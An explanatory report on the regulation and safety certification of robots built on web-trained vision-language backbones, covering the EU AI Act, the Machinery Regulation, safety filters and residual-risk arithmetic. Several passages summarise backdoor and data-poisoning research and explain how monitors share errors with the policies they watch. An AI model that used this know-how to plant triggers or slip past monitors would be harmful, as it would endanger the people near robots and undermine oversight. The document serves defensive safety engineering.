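Qwen has some of the most permissive licence terms, but US procurement rules could make it unusable for some customers. In November 2026, two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees recommended barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026). The recommendations are not law. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that Congress had advanced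 a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The committees' examples come from customer service, coding and stock-taking, but a ban could easily affect robots. The backbone of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 began as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and MolmoAct2 apparently contains a Qwen3 language model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin.

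Whether a ban would cover such descendants depends on how the rule defines a Chinese model. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. It would help a robot maker's certifier even without a ban, since this kind of ancestry is easy to overlook. The House committee estimates that replacing an embedded model can take months. A robot maker would also have to repeat the acceptance tests.

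### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a robot's control program, from general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into systems. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to produce three documents about it.

| Document | Who may see it | Main contents |
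|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, data, tests and computing power |
| Documentation for integrators (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build the model into a system | Intended tasks, architecture, inputs and outputs, licence, tools for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the data |
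| Training-data summary | Everyone | The main collections and sources of training data, on an official form |

The second document is the one a robot maker would want. It must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal obligations. But the developer may protect trade secrets, and a few paragraphs could be enough to describe the type and origin of billions of training images.

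The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. Exempt developers must still publish the training-data summary and have a copyright policy.

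Under the exemption, robot makers can demand less documentation for backbones with freer licences. Alibaba's Apache licence for Qwen3-VL appears to meet the conditions, so Alibaba would owe integrators no Annex XII document. Llama's licence does not meet them, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Google's restrictions on Gemma are harder to classify, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept some limits on dangerous uses.

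Small backbones may escape Article 53 altogether. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Google trained the 2.5-billion-parameter language model in PaliGemma on up to about 3 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 2.5 billion × 3 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²² floating-point operations, a little under half the threshold. The image encoder and the joint training add more, so PaliGemma may be close to the threshold, and Google could reasonably argue that it falls below it. Qwen3-VL-2B is well above the threshold, at roughly 4 × 10²³, because Alibaba trained its language model on about 36 trillion tokens.

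Fine-tuning a backbone rarely makes a robot company the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, it does if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, or more than a third of the threshold when that figure is unknown. MolmoAct2's robot training took 9,216 processor hours. At 40% of the processors' top speed, that is about 1.3 × 10²² operations, well below both limits.

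These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the EU market by then, including PaliGemma and Gemma 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### How the Digital Omnibus removed robots from Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act would be more useful to a robot maker. It covers the supply chain for high-risk AI systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A company becomes the provider, and so responsible for compliance, if it sells a high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

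In July 2026 the EU strengthened this article through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). When a new company takes over as provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not become a high-risk one.

A separate paragraph requires the provider and its suppliers of components, including AI models, to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so even Alibaba would have to sign such an agreement. Authorities can fine companies that ignore either duty.

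An assessor of a robot would want this kind of help, but the Omnibus removed it for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, but only a handful of its articles, not including Article 25, apply to high-risk AI in products under Section B. The Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have amended the AI Act and aviation law but not machinery law.

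Medical devices remain in Section A, so the maker of a robotic endoscope with a learned safety component is due to gain the right to a supplier's cooperation on 2 August 2028, while the maker of a factory arm with the same backbone is not. Article 53 should still help both makers because it concerns the general-purpose model rather than the product containing it.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but the list does not include Article 25.

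*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the new law, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), see a two-year gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The commentary is right that most requirements for the machine will return. But the supplier's duty was not moved with them, so a robot maker who needs answers from Google is in the same position during the gap as after it ends in 2028.

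### What goes into the technical file

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, an Austrian compliance software company, notes that a correction changed the date from the original 14 January. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January must meet the old Machinery Directive, and later ones must meet the new regulation.

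A manufacturer must prepare a technical file before selling a machine and keep it available to authorities for at least ten years. The file contains a description of the machine and its intended use, the risk assessment, drawings, the protective measures, the standards used, test results and the instructions. Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance.

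If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it. The supplier's manual for a laser scanner would cover most of this. If a robot policy built on PaliGemma detects people by camera, the description would also have to cover PaliGemma's web training, and the robot maker knows only what Google has published about that.

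The regulation also sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. A robot maker can meet much of this with conventional limits and logging, without understanding the backbone.

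### When an outside body must assess a learned safety function

Manufacturers assess most industrial robots themselves, but Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists exceptions. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, Part A products always need a notified body, a government-approved independent assessor. Manufacturers of Part B products can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has officially listed.

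Part A covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems. These entries should not apply if a policy moves the arm while a conventional scanner stops it, because the learned part does not ensure a safety function. They probably apply if the policy also decides when the arm must stop for a person.

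The uncertainty comes from the word "self-evolving". A backbone fixed after training does not evolve while the robot works, so a manufacturer could argue that it needs no notified body. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a reading based on the system's capabilities and not only on when it learns. It points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems no longer change their parameters. If the entries covered only systems that keep learning in use, almost no current product would need this assessment. That makes Intertek's reading more plausible, and a careful manufacturer should plan for a notified body.

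Official guidance has not settled the point. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters of its own guide in November 2026, but that guide's editors had not fully agreed on the material about AI safety functions. In an undated *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the two AI entries until at least 24 months after the interpretation was final, but the Omnibus did not postpone them.

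The answer also determines whether the AI counts as high-risk. As amended, the AI Act treats a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is only automation or convenience. Any policy that can swing a heavy arm into a worker could meet that definition. But the AI is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment, so a policy behind a conventional scanner would normally not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for classifying systems instead of a complete list of high-risk ones.

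### One robot maker's position in March 2027

Physical Intelligence supplied the π0 policy, and Google supplied its backbone. If an Italian company downloads π0, fine-tunes it to pack boxes and starts selling a robot that runs it in March 2027, that company is the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, regardless of what it changed in the network.

If a certified scanner protects people, the company can assess the robot itself. The company's technical file needs evidence that the scanner, brakes and speed limits work, and that the policy cannot disable them. If the policy itself has to recognise people, the company probably has to go to a notified body. One route is an EU type-examination, where the body checks the technical file and a sample of the machine. The body would ask about PaliGemma, and the company could give only limited answers.

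| What the company needs | What it can get |
|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and input formats | Already published |
| Access for testing | Unlimited tests on its downloaded copy |
| Origin and type of the web data | A broad description, if Annex XII applies to PaliGemma, possibly not until August 2027 |
| Known failure modes | Whatever Google and outside researchers have published |
| The robot recordings used to train π0 | A description, unless Physical Intelligence agrees to share them |
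| The web images and captions | No right to see them |
| Warning of faults found later | No right to one without a contract |

The company can document its own fine-tuning completely, from the recordings to the final test results. It can also ask Google or Physical Intelligence for a contract that covers the missing items. Neither has to agree, and a small company that has paid nothing for the model has little bargaining power. If a supplier sold the model in the EU as a safety component, it would have to produce its own file, but Google does not offer PaliGemma for that purpose.

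Manufacturers still need a thorough risk assessment despite the missing records. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The state of science arguably includes published research on adversarial patches and surviving backdoors. A company that ignored this research because Google's documents did not mention it would be taking a legal risk.

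The company's customer can also take on these duties. A customer who fine-tunes the policy for a new task becomes the robot's manufacturer if the company did not plan for the change and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective devices. The customer would then have to assess the robot with even less information about its training.

Compliance could become harder in August 2028 for a robot whose policy detects people. The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems use training data of suitable quality. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This definition seems to include the web images that helped to fit π0's parameters.

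The Commission could limit the requirement to data the manufacturer controls, which would leave the web training data unexamined. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to account for data that Google has no duty to show it. EASA's draft raises the same question for aircraft, but a robot manufacturer would face it under a binding law.

### Whether a training-data summary would satisfy a certifier

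A training-data summary would not satisfy a certifier who needed evidence about a safety function. The official form is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, so it does not cover most of what a safety assessor would ask. Developers use it to name large public datasets, describe other sources and give the amount of data in broad ranges. For data collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer.

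| A certifier's question | Integrator documentation | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of data did the developer use? | Yes | Yes |
| Which websites supplied the most? | Possibly | Yes |
| How many images show hands near moving tools? | No | No |
| How many captions are wrong? | No | No |
| Did the data include the scenes in the robot's tests? | No | No |
| Did anyone plant harmful examples? | No | No |

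The last question is the hardest because, in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in a language model. An attacker could put that many on one small website, which would probably be among the 90% of domains that the summary leaves out. Even if the summary included the domain, it would not mark those documents as harmful.

The summary could still help an assessor choose tests. If the sources are mostly shopping sites and photo collections, the assessor might ask for more trials with workers in helmets and gloves, or with hands partly hidden by a gripper. If the summary names a dataset in which researchers have found mislabelled or poisoned items, the assessor can test for those faults.

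A certifier would learn more by examining the web data under a confidentiality agreement. For high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices, the AI Act gives notified bodies full access to the training data where their assessment requires it. But the Omnibus does not include this right among the rules that machinery law must adopt, and a robot maker could not hand over data that only Google has. The AI Office can demand the fuller technical documentation, which covers how the developer selected the data and looked for bias. But this documentation only describes the data, and a developer whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to write it.

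## What risk remains when the backbone is given no safety credit

A robot maker that cannot get the missing records can write a safety case that doesn't depend on trusting the backbone. The maker assumes that the whole policy might command any movement at any moment, and relies on separate safety functions to protect people. These functions limit speed and force, and stop the arm when someone enters a monitored zone or presses an emergency stop. Engineers can specify and test each function in the usual way, provided the policy can't switch it off.

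Suppose a laser scanner guards an arm, and the scanner and brakes together need 0.4 seconds to bring the arm to rest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a common design assumption, covers 64 centimetres in that time. If the arm can travel another 25 centimetres before it stops, the scanner must trigger the stop while the person is still at least 89 centimetres away, plus an allowance for measurement error, and none of these numbers depends on the backbone.

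### How a safety filter corrects a command

A protective stop interrupts the robot's work. A safety filter between the policy and the motors is meant to avoid that by changing a dangerous command as little as possible.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter for π0.5 that encloses the gripper and the nearest obstacle in ellipsoids and computes h, a measure of the gap between them. At every control step, it calculates the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

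dh/dt ≥ −10h.

The permitted approach speed therefore shrinks with the gap. The gripper may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres and up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre, but it may not approach at all when the gap is zero. If the policy commands 0.3 metres per second towards a bottle 1 centimetre away, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.1 and can leave sideways motion unchanged. This calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

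Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. But to draw the obstacle's ellipsoid, their system first uses a vision-language model to pick the object most likely to be in the way, then locates it with a detector and depth cameras.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, extended the same simulated tests to moving obstacles. Their filter updates the tracked position of every object at each step. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks, all run with π0.5.

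| Obstacles | Filter | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Fixed | Hu and colleagues | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Moving | None | 23.8% | 69.4% |
| Moving | Obstacle located once, at the start | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Moving | Park and colleagues | 73.1% | 69.1% |

Both filters prevent most collisions, and the first also helps the robot finish its tasks, because the robot knocks fewer things over on the way. But more than a quarter of attempts still end in a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Both filters protect only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

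Some losses don't show up in the averages. With the first filter, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the robot into positions that were rare in its training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

The second filter has a weakness that matters more to a certifier, because it relies on π0.5's own attention, the weights that determine which parts of the image influence the motion. It uses them to identify the object the robot is meant to pick up, which it must not treat as an obstacle. If a fault in the backbone made the policy reach for the wrong object, the filter would probably stop treating that object as an obstacle. A safety case that gives the backbone no credit therefore can't rely on this filter.

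Filters work best when they need only the robot's own geometry and joint sensors. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added a filter to Octo, a general-purpose policy, and had a real arm play air hockey. The constraints kept the tool on the table surface, the arm clear of the table and the joints within their range. Octo never violated them with the filter, but without it the violations were heavy and increased as training went on. Engineers had to write these constraints by hand, which is easy for a fixed table and much harder for a kitchen.

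Filters that use camera images are less dependable. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes learned filters that take their constraints from written instructions. They reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filters used images.

### A network that aviation need not trust

Aviation researchers have shown how to give a neural network no safety credit and still guarantee the system's output. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose correct advice is already listed in a large table. The researchers train a small network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry, about 39 million in all, and store each entry it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

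The network alone was right for 99.65% of inputs in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the smaller table, both systems agree with the original on every listed input. A worse network would make that table larger but would not make the advice less correct, so nobody has to understand the network or know how its developers trained it. The guarantee does not cover values between the listed inputs, which the system rounds to the nearest entry.

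A robot policy can't use this method, because nobody has a table of correct motions or could list every possible input. The number of possible colour images of just 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits. A robot maker can only check a few properties of each command, such as its speed, and a motion that passes those checks can still be dangerous.

### Dangerous tasks done gently

A robot can hand a knife to a small child slowly, with little force and without leaving its permitted zone. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of decision safety, as opposed to action safety, which covers collisions, forces and joint limits. A physical filter can't detect that handing over a knife is wrong in this situation. A program that reasons about the scene might, but it can't react fast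 enough to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore argue for several separate safeguards, each aimed at a different kind of failure.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often robot policies carry out dangerous tasks. They built 51 simulated scenarios that pair a dangerous task with safe versions needing nearly the same movement. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous task is to put it on a stovetop. Without the safe version, a robot that failed the dangerous task because it couldn't make the movement might seem cautious.

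OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0 were fine-tuned on safe demonstrations only, then tested on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As each policy got better at the safe tasks during training, it also got better at the dangerous ones. π0, the most capable of the four, finished with average success rates of 36% on safe tasks and 33% on dangerous ones.

Even these figures understate the danger, because a robot may drop the object at the last moment. Chen and colleagues also recorded when the robot came close to causing harm, such as by holding a plug at the socket. π0 did so in 61% of its dangerous attempts.

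They repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka arm, using harmless substitutes and a soft mannequin for the baby. They ran 100 trials per instruction. They also tried refusal training, which adds demonstrations in which the robot starts a dangerous task and then withdraws.

| Task on the real arm | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
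| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training is clearly worth doing, and it barely reduced π0's performance on the safe tasks. But after zero completions in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly those whose safe and dangerous versions looked alike, such as handing things to a baby. The method also depends on someone having anticipated the danger.

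### Successful tasks that break physical limits

SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, tests physical safety. Besides the limits on contact force, tilt and disturbed objects, it checks for excessive joint torque, a slipping grasp and an arm that hits itself. Its kitchen tests are harder than the LIBERO ones and use RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchens. Nine policies each made 50 attempts at 18 kinds of task, and between 38% and 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one limit.

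Policies that succeeded more often were not safer. Among five that faced identical starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of attempts that stayed within the limits ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%. The most successful policy therefore also had the most unsafe successes, which made up 37.7% of all its attempts.

Some of this comes from the tasks or from where Fan and colleagues set the limits, since every policy broke a limit in every successful attempt to move an object from a drawer to a counter. Simulated contact forces are also imprecise. In a small trial on a real hobby arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

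Independent safety functions could prevent many of these violations. Joint sensors can measure torque, and a controller can limit it without information about the task. The controller has to act quickly, because in LIBERO attempts with excessive force, the force typically stayed above the limit for only one control step. A monitor that waited for the next camera image could easily miss it. Tilt is harder to limit because a filter needs information about whether the robot is holding a full cup or an empty one.

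### Working out the remaining risk

Suppose the policy issues dangerous commands at a rate of r per hour. The safety functions can recognise a share c of them as dangerous, and they fail on a fraction p of those they should catch. The rate of dangerous commands that reach the motors is

r[(1 − c) + cp].

The first term covers hazards the safety functions cannot recognise, and the second covers failures of the functions themselves. With r = 0.01, c = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the result is

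0.01 × (0.01 + 0.00099) = 0.00011 per hour,

or about one dangerous command in 9,100 hours. Hazards that the functions cannot recognise account for 91% of it. The numbers are made up, but they show which improvements matter.

| Change | Remaining rate per hour | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000110 | 9,100 hours |
| Safety functions fail a tenth as often | 0.000101 | 9,900 hours |
| Safety functions recognise 99.9% of hazards | 0.000020 | 50,000 hours |
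| Policy issues a tenth as many dangerous commands | 0.000011 | 91,000 hours |
| Safety functions recognise only 90% of hazards | 0.001009 | 990 hours |

A more reliable scanner barely reduces the risk in this example. The maker has to widen the range of hazards the safety functions detect or make the policy less dangerous.

PL d, the level that many robot safety functions must meet, allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. The rate in the first row is 110 times higher. The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because PL d covers failures of the safety function itself and a dangerous command doesn't always injure anyone. It still shows that excellent safety functions can leave a robot well short of the standard people expect of machinery.

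The formula also shows that the policy's behaviour still matters. A certifier who assumes nothing about the policy has no reason to accept r = 0.01, so the maker has to support that figure by testing the finished robot. This is feasible because 300 hours without a dangerous command are enough at 95% confidence, and the maker could repeat the tests for each new version.

Establishing c is much harder. To show that the functions recognise at least 99% of dangerous commands, the maker needs about 300 independent examples, all of them recognised. At 0.01 dangerous commands per hour, collecting 300 would take 30,000 hours. Engineers can stage dangerous situations instead, as Chen and colleagues did, but then the examples include only dangers the engineers thought of.

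A planted trigger could also raise r sharply whenever it was in view, and a speed limiter would not detect a command to pour bleach into a drink.

### Whether a second vision-language model can watch the first

The obvious way to raise c is to add a monitor that interprets scenes. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) gives some support. In three robot case studies, general-purpose vision-language models produced useful warnings before unsafe events, although the researchers tested them only on recordings.

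Chen and colleagues tried such a monitor on the HazardArena tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B received the instruction and a camera image at the start and about every 20 steps after that, and could make the robot hold still. It detected all electrical, fire and privacy hazards, 93% of dangers to people, 75% of food hazards and 73% of chemical hazards. It detected none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a ring.

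If a monitor catches a share m of the hazards that the other functions cannot recognise, the remaining rate becomes

r[(1 − c)(1 − m) + cp].

The Qwen model averaged 77% over the seven categories. With m = 0.77 and the earlier figures, the rate falls from 0.00011 to 0.000033 per hour, less than a third of what it was.

That calculation assumes the monitor performs as well on the policy's actual mistakes as it did in the test. A common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections together, would break this assumption. If the policy and the monitor both learned from web images in which a cleaner looks like a soft drink, the robot may pour the cleaner into a glass and the monitor may not detect the mistake. If m were only 0.3 on such mistakes, the rate would be 0.00008, and most of the benefit would be lost.

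The risk is greatest when the monitor and the policy have the same backbone, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes too. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) asked 13 models to judge from recordings of 2,197 attempts, drawn from 14 sources, whether a robot had completed its task. On average across pairs of models, both were wrong in 28% of the cases that at least one got wrong.

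The two best models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, had an error overlap of 0.27. If two models make equally many errors and their overlap is J, each is wrong on a share 2J/(1 + J) of the other's errors, which is roughly 43% here. If their errors were unrelated, chance alone would make the figure about 25%, their approximate overall error rate.

Choosing a model from a different developer did not reliably reduce the overlap. Gemini 3 Flash overlapped slightly more with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.30, than with Google's own Gemma. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the overlaps ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. A majority vote among the three best models cost about three times as much as using the best one alone and scored 0.78 instead of 0.76.

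Other tests gave similar results. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered questions about images. Their overlaps were between 0.32 and 0.37, and when two models were both wrong, they failed for the same reason 71% to 76% of the time. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 cases in which three separately trained models with different image encoders ignored the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer.

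Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, as were models that shared a developer or architecture. A Llama model that processes images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. These results come mostly from language tests, so they don't give a rate for robots, but they are a good reason to check a monitor's origins as carefully as the policy's.

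A more basic objection is that the reasons for giving PaliGemma no credit apply equally to Qwen3-VL. The maker would therefore have to set m to zero in the safety case, even if the monitor prevents accidents in practice.

A second model is worth adding where a false alarm does little harm, as long as it can only stop the robot and cannot override another safety function. It should be built on a different backbone, and the maker should test it on the policy's mistakes. For known hazards, a narrower device is easier to certify because an engineer can write a specification for what it does, such as detecting whether the knife is missing from its holder.

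### The cost in speed and usefulness

Every safeguard makes the robot slower or stops it more often. An arm limited to 250 millimetres per second takes four seconds to move a metre, compared with about one second for an arm that runs at a metre per second. The filter that tracked moving obstacles used 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step, which left almost no time for better perception.

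Monitors also cause needless stops. The Qwen model raised false alarms on 10% of safe tasks on average, and on 33% in the fire category. At the average rate, a robot that did 200 safe tasks a day would stop about 20 times for no reason, and its owner would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Stopping is not always safe either. A two-legged robot may fall over when its motors lose power, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame leaves the pan there. The maker of such a robot has to define another safe state and show that the robot can reach it without relying on the policy.

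### Which robots this leaves acceptable

A caged industrial arm is the easiest case. The fence and interlocked gate keep people out of reach, so they protect against nearly every movement the policy could command. The main remaining risks are objects thrown over the fence, fires, and defects in the product that hurt someone later. If the maker deals with those separately, a certifier can accept the robot without knowing anything about its backbone.

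A collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence, is acceptable for a narrower range of work. Limits on speed and force protect a worker from the arm but not from a blade or a hot part in its gripper. The maker can remove most of those hazards by restricting the robot to blunt, light, cool objects and a fixed list of tasks. Packing soft goods into boxes could meet these conditions. If the robot handles knives or chemicals, the safety case again depends on the policy choosing safe actions.

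A general-purpose household robot is not acceptable on this argument alone. Its owner expects it to use the stove, the cleaning cupboard and the cutlery drawer, perhaps with a child in the room, and no safety function that engineers can currently specify would detect more than part of what could go wrong. A light, weak robot that only folds laundry in a room without such hazards might be acceptable, but it would make little use of the broad knowledge for which its maker chose a web-trained backbone.
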